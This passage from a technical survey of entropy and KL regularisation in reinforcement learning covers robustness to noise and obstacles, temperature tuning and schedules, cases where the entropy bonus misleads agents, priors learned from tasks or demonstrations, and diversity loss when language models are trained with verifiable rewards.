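In the hardest test, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and an adversarial search algorithm moved the hole to the worst position it could find for each policy. Both agents succeeded nearly every time after small shifts. When the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded, and neither could handle larger shifts.

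Adding noise to a deterministic policy did not have the same effect. In a navigation task, the agent had to pass between penalized regions to reach open space, where the researchers later added an L-shaped obstacle. The maximum-entropy policy was nearly deterministic between the penalized regions and more random after passing them, and it often got around the obstacle. A deterministic policy with independent Gaussian noise could also get around it, but only with so much noise that the agent entered the penalized regions. The entropy bonus helps because the agent learns where it can act randomly without losing much reward.

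### Staying where many actions are safe

The obstacle tests depend on the agent still acting randomly after training. A second effect survives even if the agent always takes its most probable action. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, study tasks with failure states that the agent must never enter. An action is safe, or "viable", if the agent can still avoid failure indefinitely afterwards. A policy that takes only safe actions satisfies

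H(π(·|s)) ≤ log(number of safe actions in s)

A state with few safe actions offers little entropy, so the entropy bonus encourages the agent to avoid such states and the states that tend to lead to them.

Massiani and colleagues measure robustness by the policy's cumulative entropy over time, with later steps discounted. Counting the safe actions in each state along the agent's path is not enough, because a state may have many safe actions that mostly lead to states with only one safe action. They prove that this cumulative entropy never falls as the temperature rises. The result follows almost directly from the fact that a higher temperature gives entropy more weight, and they leave a proof about noise tolerance to future work.

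The first example is a grid with three cliff cells in the middle of the bottom row and a target column on the right. Each move gives a reward of −1. In the "fenced" version, moves into the cliff are unavailable, so an agent beside it has three moves instead of four, and the entropy of its action choice there is at most 1.10 nats instead of 1.39. As α rises, the agent's most probable path moves further from the cliff and takes longer to reach the target. If the agent maximises entropy alone, its most probable path from the left side leads to the top left corner and never reaches the target.

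When designers replace the entropy bonus with a complexity penalty, the effect depends on the prior. If the prior is uniform over the moves available in each state, the agent can avoid the penalty everywhere, including beside the cliff, so the penalty gives it no reason to stay away from the edge. To give it a reason, the prior must assign some probability to the unsafe move. With a uniform prior over all four moves, avoiding one of them incurs a penalty of at least 0.29α per step.

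An agent that learns from experience does not know in advance which actions are safe, so Massiani and colleagues let it enter the cliff and penalize it when it does. They prove that a large enough finite penalty makes every unsafe action as improbable as desired, and the most probable action safe in every state from which the agent can still avoid failure. The penalty has to grow with the temperature α. If two actions are otherwise equal, a failure penalty of 10 makes the unsafe one 0.005% as likely as the safe one at α = 1, but 14% as likely at α = 5.

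Random exploration can produce similar caution. In Sutton and Barto's cliff example, an agent that learns the value of its own ε-greedy behaviour keeps away from the edge, because its estimates account for occasionally stepping off. An ordinary Q-learning agent estimates the value of acting perfectly, so it walks along the edge.

### Tests with noisy actions

Massiani and colleagues then trained soft actor–critic agents on two simulated tasks without external noise, with 25 agents at each temperature. After training, they ran each agent for 100 episodes, adding uniform random noise to the most probable action in each state. An episode counted as a success if the agent avoided failure.

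In the first task, a pendulum starts upright, and the reward increases as it leans closer to 40°. The motor is too weak to hold it at that angle, and the pendulum fails if it reaches 90°. The second task uses the Hopper robot, which fails if it leaves a roughly upright posture. The table gives success rates for noise of up to 50% and up to 100% of the maximum control signal.

| α | Pendulum, half | Pendulum, full | Hopper, half | Hopper, full |
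|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 83% | 48% |

The agents trained at higher temperatures tolerated much more noise. On the pendulum, they did this by holding it closer to upright, giving up some of the reward for leaning. The Hopper results varied widely between training runs. At high temperatures, some agents hopped forward slowly, while others stood still, which is very safe but abandons the task. Even without noise, the success rate at α = 1 was 89%, compared with 100% at α = 0.8.

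Massiani and colleagues tested whether the agent still obeys a constraint, whereas Eysenbach and Levine tested whether the return stays high when the environment changes. A Hopper that stands still obeys the constraint but earns a low return, and a policy can keep a high average return while failing badly in a few episodes. Designers who want the agent to obey the constraint have to include a penalty for breaking it, because the entropy bonus does not depend on which states count as failures.

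The gain also depends on keeping the temperature high during training. Many implementations lower it towards zero as the agent improves, but Massiani and colleagues advise against this if robustness matters. Training at a high temperature and then deploying only the policy's most probable action is different from lowering the temperature during training, because the values behind that action still reflect the entropy available later.

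### A controller that gains no tolerance

In the linear-quadratic problem, an entropy bonus does not make the controller's average action more robust. In the earlier example, x′ = x + u, the agent moves by −0.618x on average with or without the bonus. Zhang and colleagues show that during training, too, each exact round of soft policy iteration changes the average action in the same way as ordinary policy iteration, and the temperature affects only the noise.

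Suppose the actuator is stronger than expected and delivers k times the agent's chosen action. Each step then multiplies x by 1 − 0.618k on average. The error shrinks as long as this factor is between −1 and 1, so the controller remains stable up to k = 3.24. Raising the temperature does not change this limit.

The bonus has no effect on the mean because the agent has the same room for random choice in every state. The cliff and the pendulum differ because the agent has less room for random choice near their failure states.

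A Gaussian prior centred on zero does change the mean, because it adds to the penalty on large actions. At α = 2 and with a prior variance of 1, the gain falls to 0.5, and the controller remains stable until the actuator is 4 times too strong. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for an unstable system, x′ = 1.1x + u, in which errors grow by 10% per step if the agent does nothing.

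| Prior | α | Gain for x′ = x + u | Stable actuator strengths, x′ = x + u | Stable actuator strengths, x′ = 1.1x + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Any | 0.618 | Up to 3.24 times | 0.14 to 2.99 times |
| Normal, variance 1 | 2 | 0.500 | Up to 4 times | 0.17 to 3.57 times |
| Normal, variance 1 | 10 | 0.333 | Up to 6 times | 0.23 to 4.90 times |

The unstable system needs a minimum amount of correction. A controller trained with the Gaussian prior acts more gently, so it tolerates strong actuators better and weak ones worse. If wear reduced the actuator to 20% of its normal strength, the controllers in the first two rows would still be stable, but the one in the third would not. The prior therefore improves robustness only when the actuator is stronger than expected. Designers could get the same average behaviour without any randomness by raising the control cost in the reward.

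### Rewarding varied states

An entropy bonus on actions can leave an agent dependent on a single route, with small random deviations along it. State-entropy regularisation instead adds α times the entropy of the distribution of states the agent visits. This rewards the agent for spreading its visits over several good routes.

Ashlag and colleagues compare bonuses on action entropy and state entropy by working out the adversary each protects against. With the action-entropy bonus, the worst-case reward change in a state depends on the probabilities of the actions there. They interpret this as protection against small, local disturbances. With the state-entropy bonus, the worst-case change depends on how often the agent visits each state, which they interpret as protection against an adversary that knows where the agent usually goes and concentrates its changes there.

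For positive rewards, they also prove a lower bound on the return under changed dynamics, and this bound includes the −ε term. Their set limits the change in how often the agent visits each state, so it describes the effect of a disturbance rather than the disturbance itself. Adding an action-entropy bonus at the same temperature leaves the set unchanged but weakens the bound. They caution that the bound may not be tight, so action entropy could still help in practice.

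In experiments, agents were trained to cross an empty 8 by 8 grid, which was then changed in three ways. For each method, 25 agents were trained and each was tested for 200 episodes. Each bonus was given the largest weight that lowered performance on the original task by less than 5%.

| Change after training | Result |
|---|---|
| A long wall in a random column | State entropy clearly best |
| Seven blocks scattered at random | Both bonuses helped; action entropy slightly better |
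| Goal moved to a random cell | State entropy best, followed by action entropy |

State entropy also did better when the researchers put an obstacle in front of the puck in the robot-arm task. The agents with a state-entropy bonus also had an action-entropy bonus, because training was unstable without it. To separate the two, the researchers continued training one of these policies with state entropy alone. Its action entropy fell sharply, but it remained about as robust, which suggests that the gain came from the variety of states.

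The main practical difficulty is estimating state entropy. An agent can calculate the entropy of its action choice directly, but it has to infer the distribution of visited states from sample episodes. In a state space with D dimensions, the error of the usual estimate falls roughly as n^(−1/D) with n episodes. When D = 4, halving that error takes about 16 times as many episodes, while halving the error of a return estimate takes 4 times as many.

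Estimating state entropy from too few episodes can also reward the wrong behaviour. If the algorithm measures entropy within each episode separately, an agent can score well by repeating one long detour, which visits many cells but leaves it with only one route. In the robot-arm task, Ashlag and colleagues found that state entropy could be less robust than action entropy when each estimate used few episodes. Performance on the original task hardly changed, so designers would have to test a changed environment to notice the problem.

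Neither bonus accounts for an action's risk. Ashlag and colleagues prove that both can lower an agent's average return in its worst episodes by an arbitrarily large amount. Suppose one action always returns 10.1, and another returns 20 with probability 99% and −980 otherwise, for a mean of 10. With an entropy bonus on actions and α = 1, the agent chooses the gamble 47.5% of the time and loses 980 in about one episode out of 210. If the chance of losing then rises from 1% to 5%, the gamble's mean falls to −30 and the agent's average return falls to about −9. An agent trained without the bonus always takes the first action and still earns 10.1.

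## How strong the penalty should be, and when it misleads

At low temperatures, the complexity penalty usually reduces an agent's return only slightly. The loss can be large when a good outcome depends on precise actions, because the penalty can then lead the agent to prefer a worse outcome.

### A bound on the lost return

Let π\* be a policy with the highest ordinary return and π_α the soft optimal policy. Write KL(π) for a policy's discounted total divergence from the prior. Since π_α maximises return minus α times this divergence,

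return(π\*) − α KL(π\*) ≤ return(π_α) − α KL(π_α)

Rearranging gives

return(π\*) − return(π_α) ≤ α [ KL(π\*) − KL(π_α) ] ≤ α KL(π\*)

Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, state this bound for any prior that allows every action. If the prior is uniform, π\* diverges from it by at most log|A| per step, and the discount weights sum to 1/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most α log|A|/(1 − γ). For α = 0.1, four actions and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.1 × 1.386/0.01, or about 13.9, compared with a highest possible return of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

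For other priors, the bound depends on how probable the best action a\* is under the prior. A policy that always takes a\* diverges from the prior by log [1/π₀(a\*|s)] in each state. In the same example, the bound falls to 3.6 if the prior gives a\* a probability of 0.7 in every state, and rises to 46 if that probability is 0.01. When several actions are equally good, their total prior probability replaces π₀(a\*|s).

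The bound is often loose because it includes the full divergence of π\* from the prior, even when π_α is almost the same as π\*. Suppose an agent chooses among the same four actions at every step, and one action earns 1 while the others earn nothing.

| α | Bound on the lost return | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.9 | 0.014 |
| 0.2 | 27.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 69.3 | 28.9 |
| 1 | 138.6 | 52.5 |

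Halving α from 0.2 to 0.1 halves the bound but divides the loss by about 145. Müller and Cayci prove that whenever there are finitely many states and actions, the loss shrinks roughly as exp(−Δ/α), where Δ is the smallest difference in ordinary value between a best action and a worse one in the same state. They also prove a lower bound on the loss with the same exponent.

The exponential rate only helps once α is well below the gap Δ, which can be tiny. Continuous actions usually have no such gap, because there are always actions slightly worse than the best. In the earlier linear-quadratic example with a flat prior, the loss was exactly proportional to α. The original bound is also closer to the true loss when only one of very many actions is good. With a million actions, the loss can reach about three-quarters of the bound.

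### Fixed temperatures and entropy targets

The simplest approach is to keep α constant. In the first version of soft actor–critic, Haarnoja and colleagues did this by multiplying the rewards by 1/α. Designers then had to tune this factor for each task, as they do with the KL coefficient when training language models. A constant is also hard to choose because rewards change in size as the agent improves.

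In the later version, Haarnoja and colleagues set a target for the entropy instead. The agent maximises return subject to a minimum average entropy H̄, and α becomes the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint. After each batch of data, the algorithm applies

α ← α − η [ H(π) − H̄ ]

where η is a small step size and H(π) is the policy's average entropy over the batch. If the policy is too deterministic, α rises; if it is too random, α falls. The constraint applies to the average over states, so the policy can still be more random in some states than in others.

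A policy over actions between −1 and 1 meets the usual entropy target of −1 nat per action dimension if, for example, it is uniform over 18% of the range or roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.09. Its divergence from a uniform prior is then 1.69 nats per dimension. Automatic adjustment of α worked well in every environment in tests on simulated robots with five random seeds, and Haarnoja and colleagues concluded that it largely removes the need to tune α for each task.

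*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) points out that the standard implementation of this scheme treats the minimum entropy as an equality, so the agent settles at the target entropy instead of maximising entropy for its own sake. Designers who want the robustness that comes with a high temperature therefore have to raise the target.

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mind Your Entropy* that changing α creates another problem by shifting the value estimates, which include α times all future entropy. With six action dimensions, the usual entropy target and γ = 0.99, lowering α from 0.2 to 0.1 changes every value by about 60, although the rewards are the same. Their method, DSAC-E, trains separate networks to estimate future reward and future entropy, and combines the estimates only when it updates the policy. It also sets the entropy target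 for the discounted total over all future steps instead of for a single step.

On the four-legged Ant robot, DSAC-E achieved an average return of 8,640, compared with 7,086 for DSAC-T, the algorithm it extends. On Humanoid, the return rose from 10,829 to 12,542, but Zhan and colleagues also made the entropy target 20 times more negative for that task because the robot falls over when its actions are too random. At −20 nats per dimension, a Gaussian policy has a standard deviation of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so it is practically deterministic. The Humanoid gain may therefore come partly from having almost no randomness.

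Designers can also enforce a minimum entropy while the agent maximises reward alone. In *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (Kang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), the policy network's last layer adjusts the spread of the actions to keep entropy above the minimum. The method improved on soft actor–critic by more than 30% on HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks.

### Lowering the temperature with experience

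A third approach starts with a strong penalty and weakens it as the agent learns. Fox and colleagues proposed this in G-learning to correct a bias in Q-learning. Early value estimates are noisy, so the action with the highest estimate is often one the agent has overestimated. Taking the maximum therefore gives too high a value on average, and later updates spread the error to other states.

Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and the agent's estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1. The larger estimate averages 1.20, which is 0.20 above the better action's true value. Weighting the two estimates by a uniform prior gives an average of 0.5, which is too low. The soft value lies between these, and its average matches the true value of 1 when the temperature α is about 0.35. If more data halves the standard deviation of the errors, the temperature that removes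 the bias falls to about 0.04.

Fox and colleagues use this argument to show that some unbiased temperature exists at each update, but the argument does not give its value. So they set 1/α = kt after t updates and choose k from five short trial runs. Early updates then mostly evaluate the prior, and later ones approach ordinary Q-learning.

They tested the method on an 8 by 8 grid with walls, where the agent could slide to a neighbouring cell after each move. In the first version, every step cost 1. The second added noise with a standard deviation of 2. In the third, average costs varied between 1 and 3 depending on the state and action, and the noise had a standard deviation of 4. Each algorithm ran 100 times for 250,000 updates. They drew states and actions at random, so the results compare the update rules and not exploration.

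In both noisy versions, G-learning had the lowest bias, the most accurate values and the best policy, ahead of Q-learning, Double Q-learning and three other methods. Its advantage was smaller with fixed costs. An algorithm that only evaluated the uniform prior also beat Q-learning at first, which supports the explanation that Q-learning commits too early. The uniform-prior algorithm later fell behind because it was still estimating the values of random behaviour.

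In another cliff-walking task, agents lost 1 point per step and 5 for falling, and all of them explored by taking a random action 10% of the time. G-learning stayed further from the edge than Q-learning, and further even than Expected SARSA, which takes its own exploration into account when learning values. As in the earlier grid with a cliff, ruling out the downward move near the edge incurs a large penalty while α is high. With the coefficient reported for this task, k = 10⁻⁶, α would still be 4 after 250,000 steps, so the penalty stayed strong throughout.

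Other schedules respond to the agent's progress. *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (Adamczyk, Rojas and Kulkarni, 2026) derives one from the physics of slow cooling. The schedule lowers α slowly while rewards fluctuate a lot and faster once they settle. The evidence for it comes from a single task, the Humanoid robot, where it did better than automatic adjustment to an entropy target, which first lowered α too quickly and then had to raise it again.

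### A state that requires precision

Lowering α during training corrects errors in the estimates, but a penalty that remains can mislead an agent even when its estimates are exact. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) illustrates this with a problem in which the agent makes two decisions, each a number between −1 and 1.

A negative first action leads to a "good" state, and any other leads to a "bad" state. In the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1, and any other action gives −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1. An ordinary agent would go to the good state and choose an action near zero.

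With an entropy bonus and α = 1, the soft values are

good state: log(0.2e¹ + 1.8e⁻²⁰) = −0.61

bad state: log(2e⁻¹) = −0.31

The bad state has the higher soft value because the agent can act at random there without losing any more reward. A complexity penalty with a uniform prior subtracts log 2 from both values, which become −1.30 and −1, so the preference stays the same. The precise action lies in one tenth of the range, so a policy that chooses it diverges from the prior by log 10, or 2.30 nats. The good state is therefore worth about 1 − 2.30α and the bad state −1, and the two are equal at α = 2/2.30 = 0.87.

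| α | Value of good state, uniform prior | Probability of choosing it | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 99.95% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.15 | 85% | 0.69 |
| 1 | −1.30 | 42% | −0.15 |
| 2 | −3.61 | 21% | −0.57 |

These figures ignore discounting. Zhang and colleagues use γ = 0.99, which multiplies both values by the same factor, so the threshold does not change.

At α = 1, the exact soft policy only slightly prefers the bad state, but soft actor–critic preferred it more strongly. Its Gaussian policy had to be very narrow in the good state to avoid the −20 reward, so it had less entropy there than the exact policy would. The learned policies gave discounted values of −1.70 for the good state and −0.49 for the bad one, and the average first action settled in the middle of the wrong half. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method that Zhang and colleagues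 ran without an entropy bonus, chose the correct half.

A temperature of 1 is high for rewards of this size, but a task may require many precise actions in a row. If success took ten actions, each within a tenth of the range, the total divergence would be 23 nats, and the threshold would drop to α = 0.087.

### Adding a trap to any problem

Zhang and colleagues generalise the example to any Markov decision process with continuous actions. They pick a state s and insert a new state before each state s′ that can follow s. In the new state, one interval of actions leads to s′ and another ends the episode. Moving to s′ earns a reward of (1 − γ)V(s′), where V is the ordinary value, so the new state has the same ordinary value as s′ and the ordinary optimal policy does not change.

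The soft value of the new state also depends on the widths of the two intervals and on the reward for ending the episode. The designer can give the state any soft value by adjusting these. The soft optimal policy in s depends on the soft values of the states that follow, so the designer can steer the policy towards any possible next state. Zhang and colleagues conclude that repeating this in every state can make the soft optimal policy as bad as the worst policy in the original problem.

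More training data and better exploration only bring the agent closer to the bad choice, because that choice is the correct solution to the penalised problem. This failure is different from never finding the good state.

The construction is compatible with the bound on lost return. An agent can lose 10 units of return at α = 0.1 only if the best policy diverges from the prior by at least 100 nats. The theorem also relies on an entropy bonus, which can raise a state's value just because the state offers a wide range of harmless actions. With a complexity penalty and a fixed prior, an inserted state can lower the soft value of what follows but cannot raise it above the ordinary value. Lowering it is enough to turn the agent away from a good state, but this also lowers the soft value of s, which can affect earlier choices.

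### Tests on vehicles and robots

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same effect in three simulated control tasks: steering a wheeled vehicle along a curved path at high speed, flying a quadrotor along a path by setting the speed of each rotor, and making a four-legged robot with eight joints walk. They compared soft actor–critic at α = 0.2 with PPO, using five random seeds, and PPO did better in all three. Soft actor–critic learned well in a simpler version of the quadrotor task, where the agent controlled only thrust and pitch.

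PPO and soft actor–critic differ in many ways besides the entropy bonus. To examine the bonus more directly, the researchers trained a second value network on soft actor–critic's data but left out the entropy. At a moment when the vehicle was about to leave the path, this network gave high values only to a small set of actions that steered back and braked, as PPO had learned to do. The values that included entropy favoured driving on and turning further away, because the states that followed allowed more randomness.

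They then changed the algorithm to use these ordinary values wherever the two networks disagreed strongly about the actions in a state, and called this version SAC-AdaEnt. The table shows average returns, where higher is better, and their standard deviations.

| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor–critic, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| Soft actor–critic, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
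| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The change roughly halved the quadrotor's losses and made its results more consistent. The vehicle's average result also improved, but by less than the spread between runs. Adjusting α automatically helped on the vehicle and hurt on the quadrotor, probably because it changes α in every state. The change also improved soft Q-learning on both tasks, from −2,715 to −2,078 and from −6,083 to −4,499. Zhang and colleagues present SAC-AdaEnt as a test of their explanation, not as a practical algorithm, because comparing the two sets of values across all actions is unrealistic in high dimensions.

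The entropy bonus helped in other tasks. Soft actor-critic did better than PPO on the one-legged Hopper, on a two-link arm that had to swing upright, and in a navigation task with a wall. In the navigation task, PPO got stuck in front of the wall because moving towards the wall brought the agent closer to the goal.

### Possible remedies

Lowering α, the most obvious remedy, does not remove every trap. Zhang and colleagues argue that a trap exists at every temperature for some choice of rewards. In the two-decision problem at α = 0.1, the good state has a soft value of 0.77, so the agent would still prefer a bad state worth 0.8. But it would lose only 0.2 in reward by doing so. The loss from preferring the bad state in this problem cannot exceed 2.30α, so a lower temperature limits the damage. The robot experiments used either α = 0.2 or automatic adjustment, so they do not show whether a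 lower fixed temperature would have been enough.

Scaling up all rewards is equivalent to lowering α, but designers can also change the rewards relative to each other. At α = 1, raising the reward for the precise action from 1 to above 1.30 makes the good state preferable. Designers must know which states need precision to do this, and the change may affect what the agent does elsewhere.

Another option is to leave entropy out of the value estimates but keep it in the policy update. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (2022) recommends this version, called SACLite, after finding that including entropy in the value estimates helped little on continuous control tasks and sometimes did harm. In the two-decision problem, the two states would then have values of 1 and −1, and the agent would choose the good state 88% of the time at α = 1. However, an agent trained this way no longer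 prefers states where many actions are safe, and that preference kept agents away from cliffs in the earlier robustness tests.

Designers can also keep the penalty and change the prior. If the prior assigns total probability w to the precise actions in the good state, the good state is worth about 1 − α log(1/w), and the threshold becomes α = 2/log(1/w).

| Prior probability of the precise actions | Threshold for α | Probability of choosing the good state at α = 1 |
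|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.43 | 7% |
| 10% (uniform prior) | 0.87 | 42% |
| 20% | 1.24 | 60% |
| 50% | 2.89 | 79% |

Moving half of the prior's probability onto the precise actions more than triples the temperature at which the agent goes wrong. A prior that favours the wrong actions lowers that temperature, as in the first row, so this remedy requires some information about the right actions before training starts.

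## Informative priors: earlier tasks, demonstrations and language models

An action prior can also encode knowledge about useful behaviour. The agent then explores mainly the actions that the prior makes likely, so it learns faster if those actions are good and more slowly if they are not.

In the DeepSea grid, for example, the agent has to go right on every move to reach the reward. The table shows how a prior changes this task when reaching the reward takes 20 moves.

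| Prior probability of going right | Success rate when following the prior | Divergence of always going right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | 2.1 nats |
| 0.5 | 1 in a million | 13.9 nats |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 46.1 nats |

The penalty still gives the agent no reason to investigate what it does not know. This matters less with a good prior, because actions sampled from it already lead to useful states.

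### Behaviour priors from earlier tasks

*Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* describes how to learn a prior from a set of related tasks. The policy receives the full state, including the current goal, while the prior receives only part of it, such as a robot's joint positions and speeds. Training alternates between improving the policy under the penalty and adjusting the prior to reduce KL(π‖π₀) in the states the agent visits.

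If the prior had the same inputs as the policy, it would learn to match the policy and the penalty would vanish. When the prior isn't given the goal, the average penalty is smallest if the prior equals the policy's average over the possible goals, like the average-action priors discussed earlier. Walking towards any one goal then incurs a smaller penalty than uncoordinated leg movements, which the policy does not make for any goal.

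In the main test, a simulated four-legged robot had to push a box to one target and then walk to another. Each part earned a reward of 10, and completing both earned a bonus of 50. Agents easily got stuck walking to the target and never discovered the reward for moving the box. Priors with partial information worked better than one with full information, and agents learned fastest with a prior that received information about the robot's joints and the box but not the targets. When the robot followed this prior alone, it moved the box around, whereas with a prior that received only joint information it wandered in all directions.

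The researchers also tested whether priors transfer to new tasks. An agent first learned to visit targets in varying orders, some more common than others. It then had to learn one sequence of four targets. Before any training on the new task, a prior with a memory of earlier steps earned an average reward of 82 by acting alone, compared with 34 for a prior without memory. Agents trained with either prior learned the new sequence considerably faster than agents without one, and the prior with memory helped more.

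In a task where the agent had to bring two boxes together, one type of prior slowed learning, which the researchers traced to a few priors that had learned their original task badly. The form of the prior matters too. If the right action is −1 for some goals and +1 for others, a Gaussian prior has to cover both, so it is centred on 0, which is never right. On a box-pushing task, the policy diverged from a simple Gaussian prior by 11.35 nats on average, but by only 2.64 nats from a prior with an extra random variable that let it represent several kinds of movement.

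A penalty also lets the agent depart from the prior when the reward justifies it. The researchers compared this with a hard constraint in a task where the robot had to jump over gaps of varying width. Robots with their own controller learned to jump gaps of every width and eventually did better than robots that had to reuse the earlier movement controller unchanged.

### Priors fitted to demonstrations

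Designers can also fit a prior to recordings of an expert. They commonly train a neural network to output the mean and variance of a Gaussian over actions in each state, making the expert's actions as probable as possible. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that the variance of such priors collapses in states far from the demonstrations, so the prior gives its most certain predictions where it has no data.

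If the policy and the prior have the same variance σ², the divergence between them is

KL(π‖π₀) = (μ − μ₀)² / (2σ²)

where μ and μ₀ are their means. When the means differ by 0.5, the divergence is 12.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 125 nats at 0.001. The gradient with respect to the action also grows tenfold, from 50α to 500α. The agent is therefore under strong pressure to copy a poor guess.

To isolate this effect, Rudner and colleagues gave several priors the same mean, which on its own achieved 60% of the best performance, and set the variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. Smaller variances increased the penalties and gradients, and slowed or prevented learning.

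In a harder test, a simulated five-fingered hand had to open a door and received a reward only for success. The researchers had 25 demonstrations and again gave every prior the same mean, which opened the door about 80% of the time on its own. When the variance came from standard neural-network methods, the trained agents succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse, so following the prior's mean without any training would have worked better.

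When the variance came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, the success rate was nearly 100%. The neural-network priors in this comparison already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, so setting a minimum was not enough. The agent needs a prior that is narrow near the demonstrations and wide elsewhere.

A prior of this kind can also work with less data. On the simulated HalfCheetah robot, a Gaussian process fitted to one demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well as one fitted to 15 demonstrations. However, this kind of prior takes more computation. With 15,000 data points, each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12.

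### A language model as the prior

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. Designers commonly use the model from before reinforcement learning as the prior, and call it the reference model. The expected penalties on individual tokens add up to the KL divergence between the trained model's and the reference model's distributions over whole answers, so we can treat an answer as a single decision.

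In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer with probability 0.09 and another with probability 0.01, and is otherwise wrong. At α = 0.2, the reward multiplies the probability of each correct answer by e⁵, or about 148, before all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

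| α | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (reference model) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| → 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |

At α = 0.2, accuracy rises from 10% to 94%. But the common answer remains nine times as likely as the rare one at every temperature, because both have the same reward.

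In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this result to explain why trained language models often give less varied answers. They call a solution diverse if every high-reward answer has a high probability. The objective often has no such solution, so more data or better training cannot produce one. In the example, a model that always gives the common answer scores 0.52 at α = 0.2, while one that gives each correct answer half the time scores 0.44.

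Small differences in reward can reduce diversity much further. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one is e^(0.1/α) times as likely at the optimum. At α = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, this factor is about 10⁴³. An entropy bonus has the same effect. The optimal policy still gives every answer a non-zero probability, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty therefore prevents collapse, but a probability of 10⁻⁴³ makes no difference in practice.

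When the less likely answer has the higher reward, the temperature α determines which one the policy prefers. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the more likely answer had a reward of 0.75 and the less likely one a reward of 1. The formula gives the two answers equal probabilities at α = 0.13, and the trained policy's preference switched between α = 0.15 and α = 0.10.

### Diversity lost during training

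Training can reduce diversity well below that of the optimal policy. Suppose a model stores a separate adjustable score for each answer, and training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward without a penalty. The log-ratio of the two correct answers' probabilities, p₁ and p₂, then changes at a rate of

(p₁ − p₂)(1 − accuracy)

The ratio of the common answer's probability to the rare one's therefore keeps growing until the model makes no mistakes. In the example, it has risen from 9:1 to about 98:1 by the time accuracy reaches 94%. The rare answer still has a probability of about 0.01, so almost all of the gain has gone to the common one.

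With a penalty, the optimum restores the 9:1 ratio, but a rare answer recovers slowly, like the rarely chosen action in the earlier two-action example. At low temperatures, the penalty also does little to stop the model from giving only the common answer. At α = 0.001, a model that does this scores just 0.0001 less than the optimum.

Learning from samples makes this worse. An answer with 1% probability is missing from 85% of batches of 16 samples, and training cannot reinforce an answer that does not appear.

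*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the expected-return objective, with the KL penalty only opposing it. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (D'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes it to the way training optimises that objective, since a reward of 0 or 1 does not favour concentrating on one correct answer. The second explanation fits the example better, because without a penalty every mixture of the two correct answers earns exactly 1, and only the way training proceeds favours the common one.

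Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* that the diversity of a model's answers can keep falling after it has stopped making mistakes. In the basic policy-gradient method they study, every correct answer earns a reward of 1, so each update makes the sampled answer more likely. These changes cancel on average, but random sampling moves the probabilities apart, and the updates shrink as one answer comes to dominate. Subtracting the batch's average reward avoids this drift, because the method then makes no update when every answer in the batch is correct.

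A model that cannot represent the optimal policy may also have to trade accuracy against variety. Suppose a model picks two letters independently, the reference model is uniform over A and B, and only AA and BB are correct. Picking A or B with equal probability each time is right half the time and scores 0.50. Always writing AA is right every time and, at α = 0.2, scores 0.72 after the penalty.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a similar restriction with bigram models, in which each token depends only on the one before it. For all eight base models, training with a weak KL penalty drove the share of valid outputs towards 1 and entropy towards 0. The researchers compared the results with a target distribution that keeps only the valid outputs, in their original proportions. Other bigram models came much closer to this target, but the one with the lowest forward KL divergence,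 which takes the target as its first argument, produced valid outputs only 43% of the time.

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) consider the same target a good one for language models. They blame the loss of diversity on training with reverse KL, KL(policy ‖ target), which lets the policy ignore some of the correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues counter this kind of explanation by arguing that a sufficiently flexible model can match the target with either direction of KL.

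The two groups also differ on what counts as diversity. Kruszewski and colleagues want to preserve everything the reference model could do. A 9:1 ratio between correct answers does this, but it fails the standard of GX-Chen and colleagues. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not separate the effects of training from the limits of the model.

### Errors in estimating the penalty

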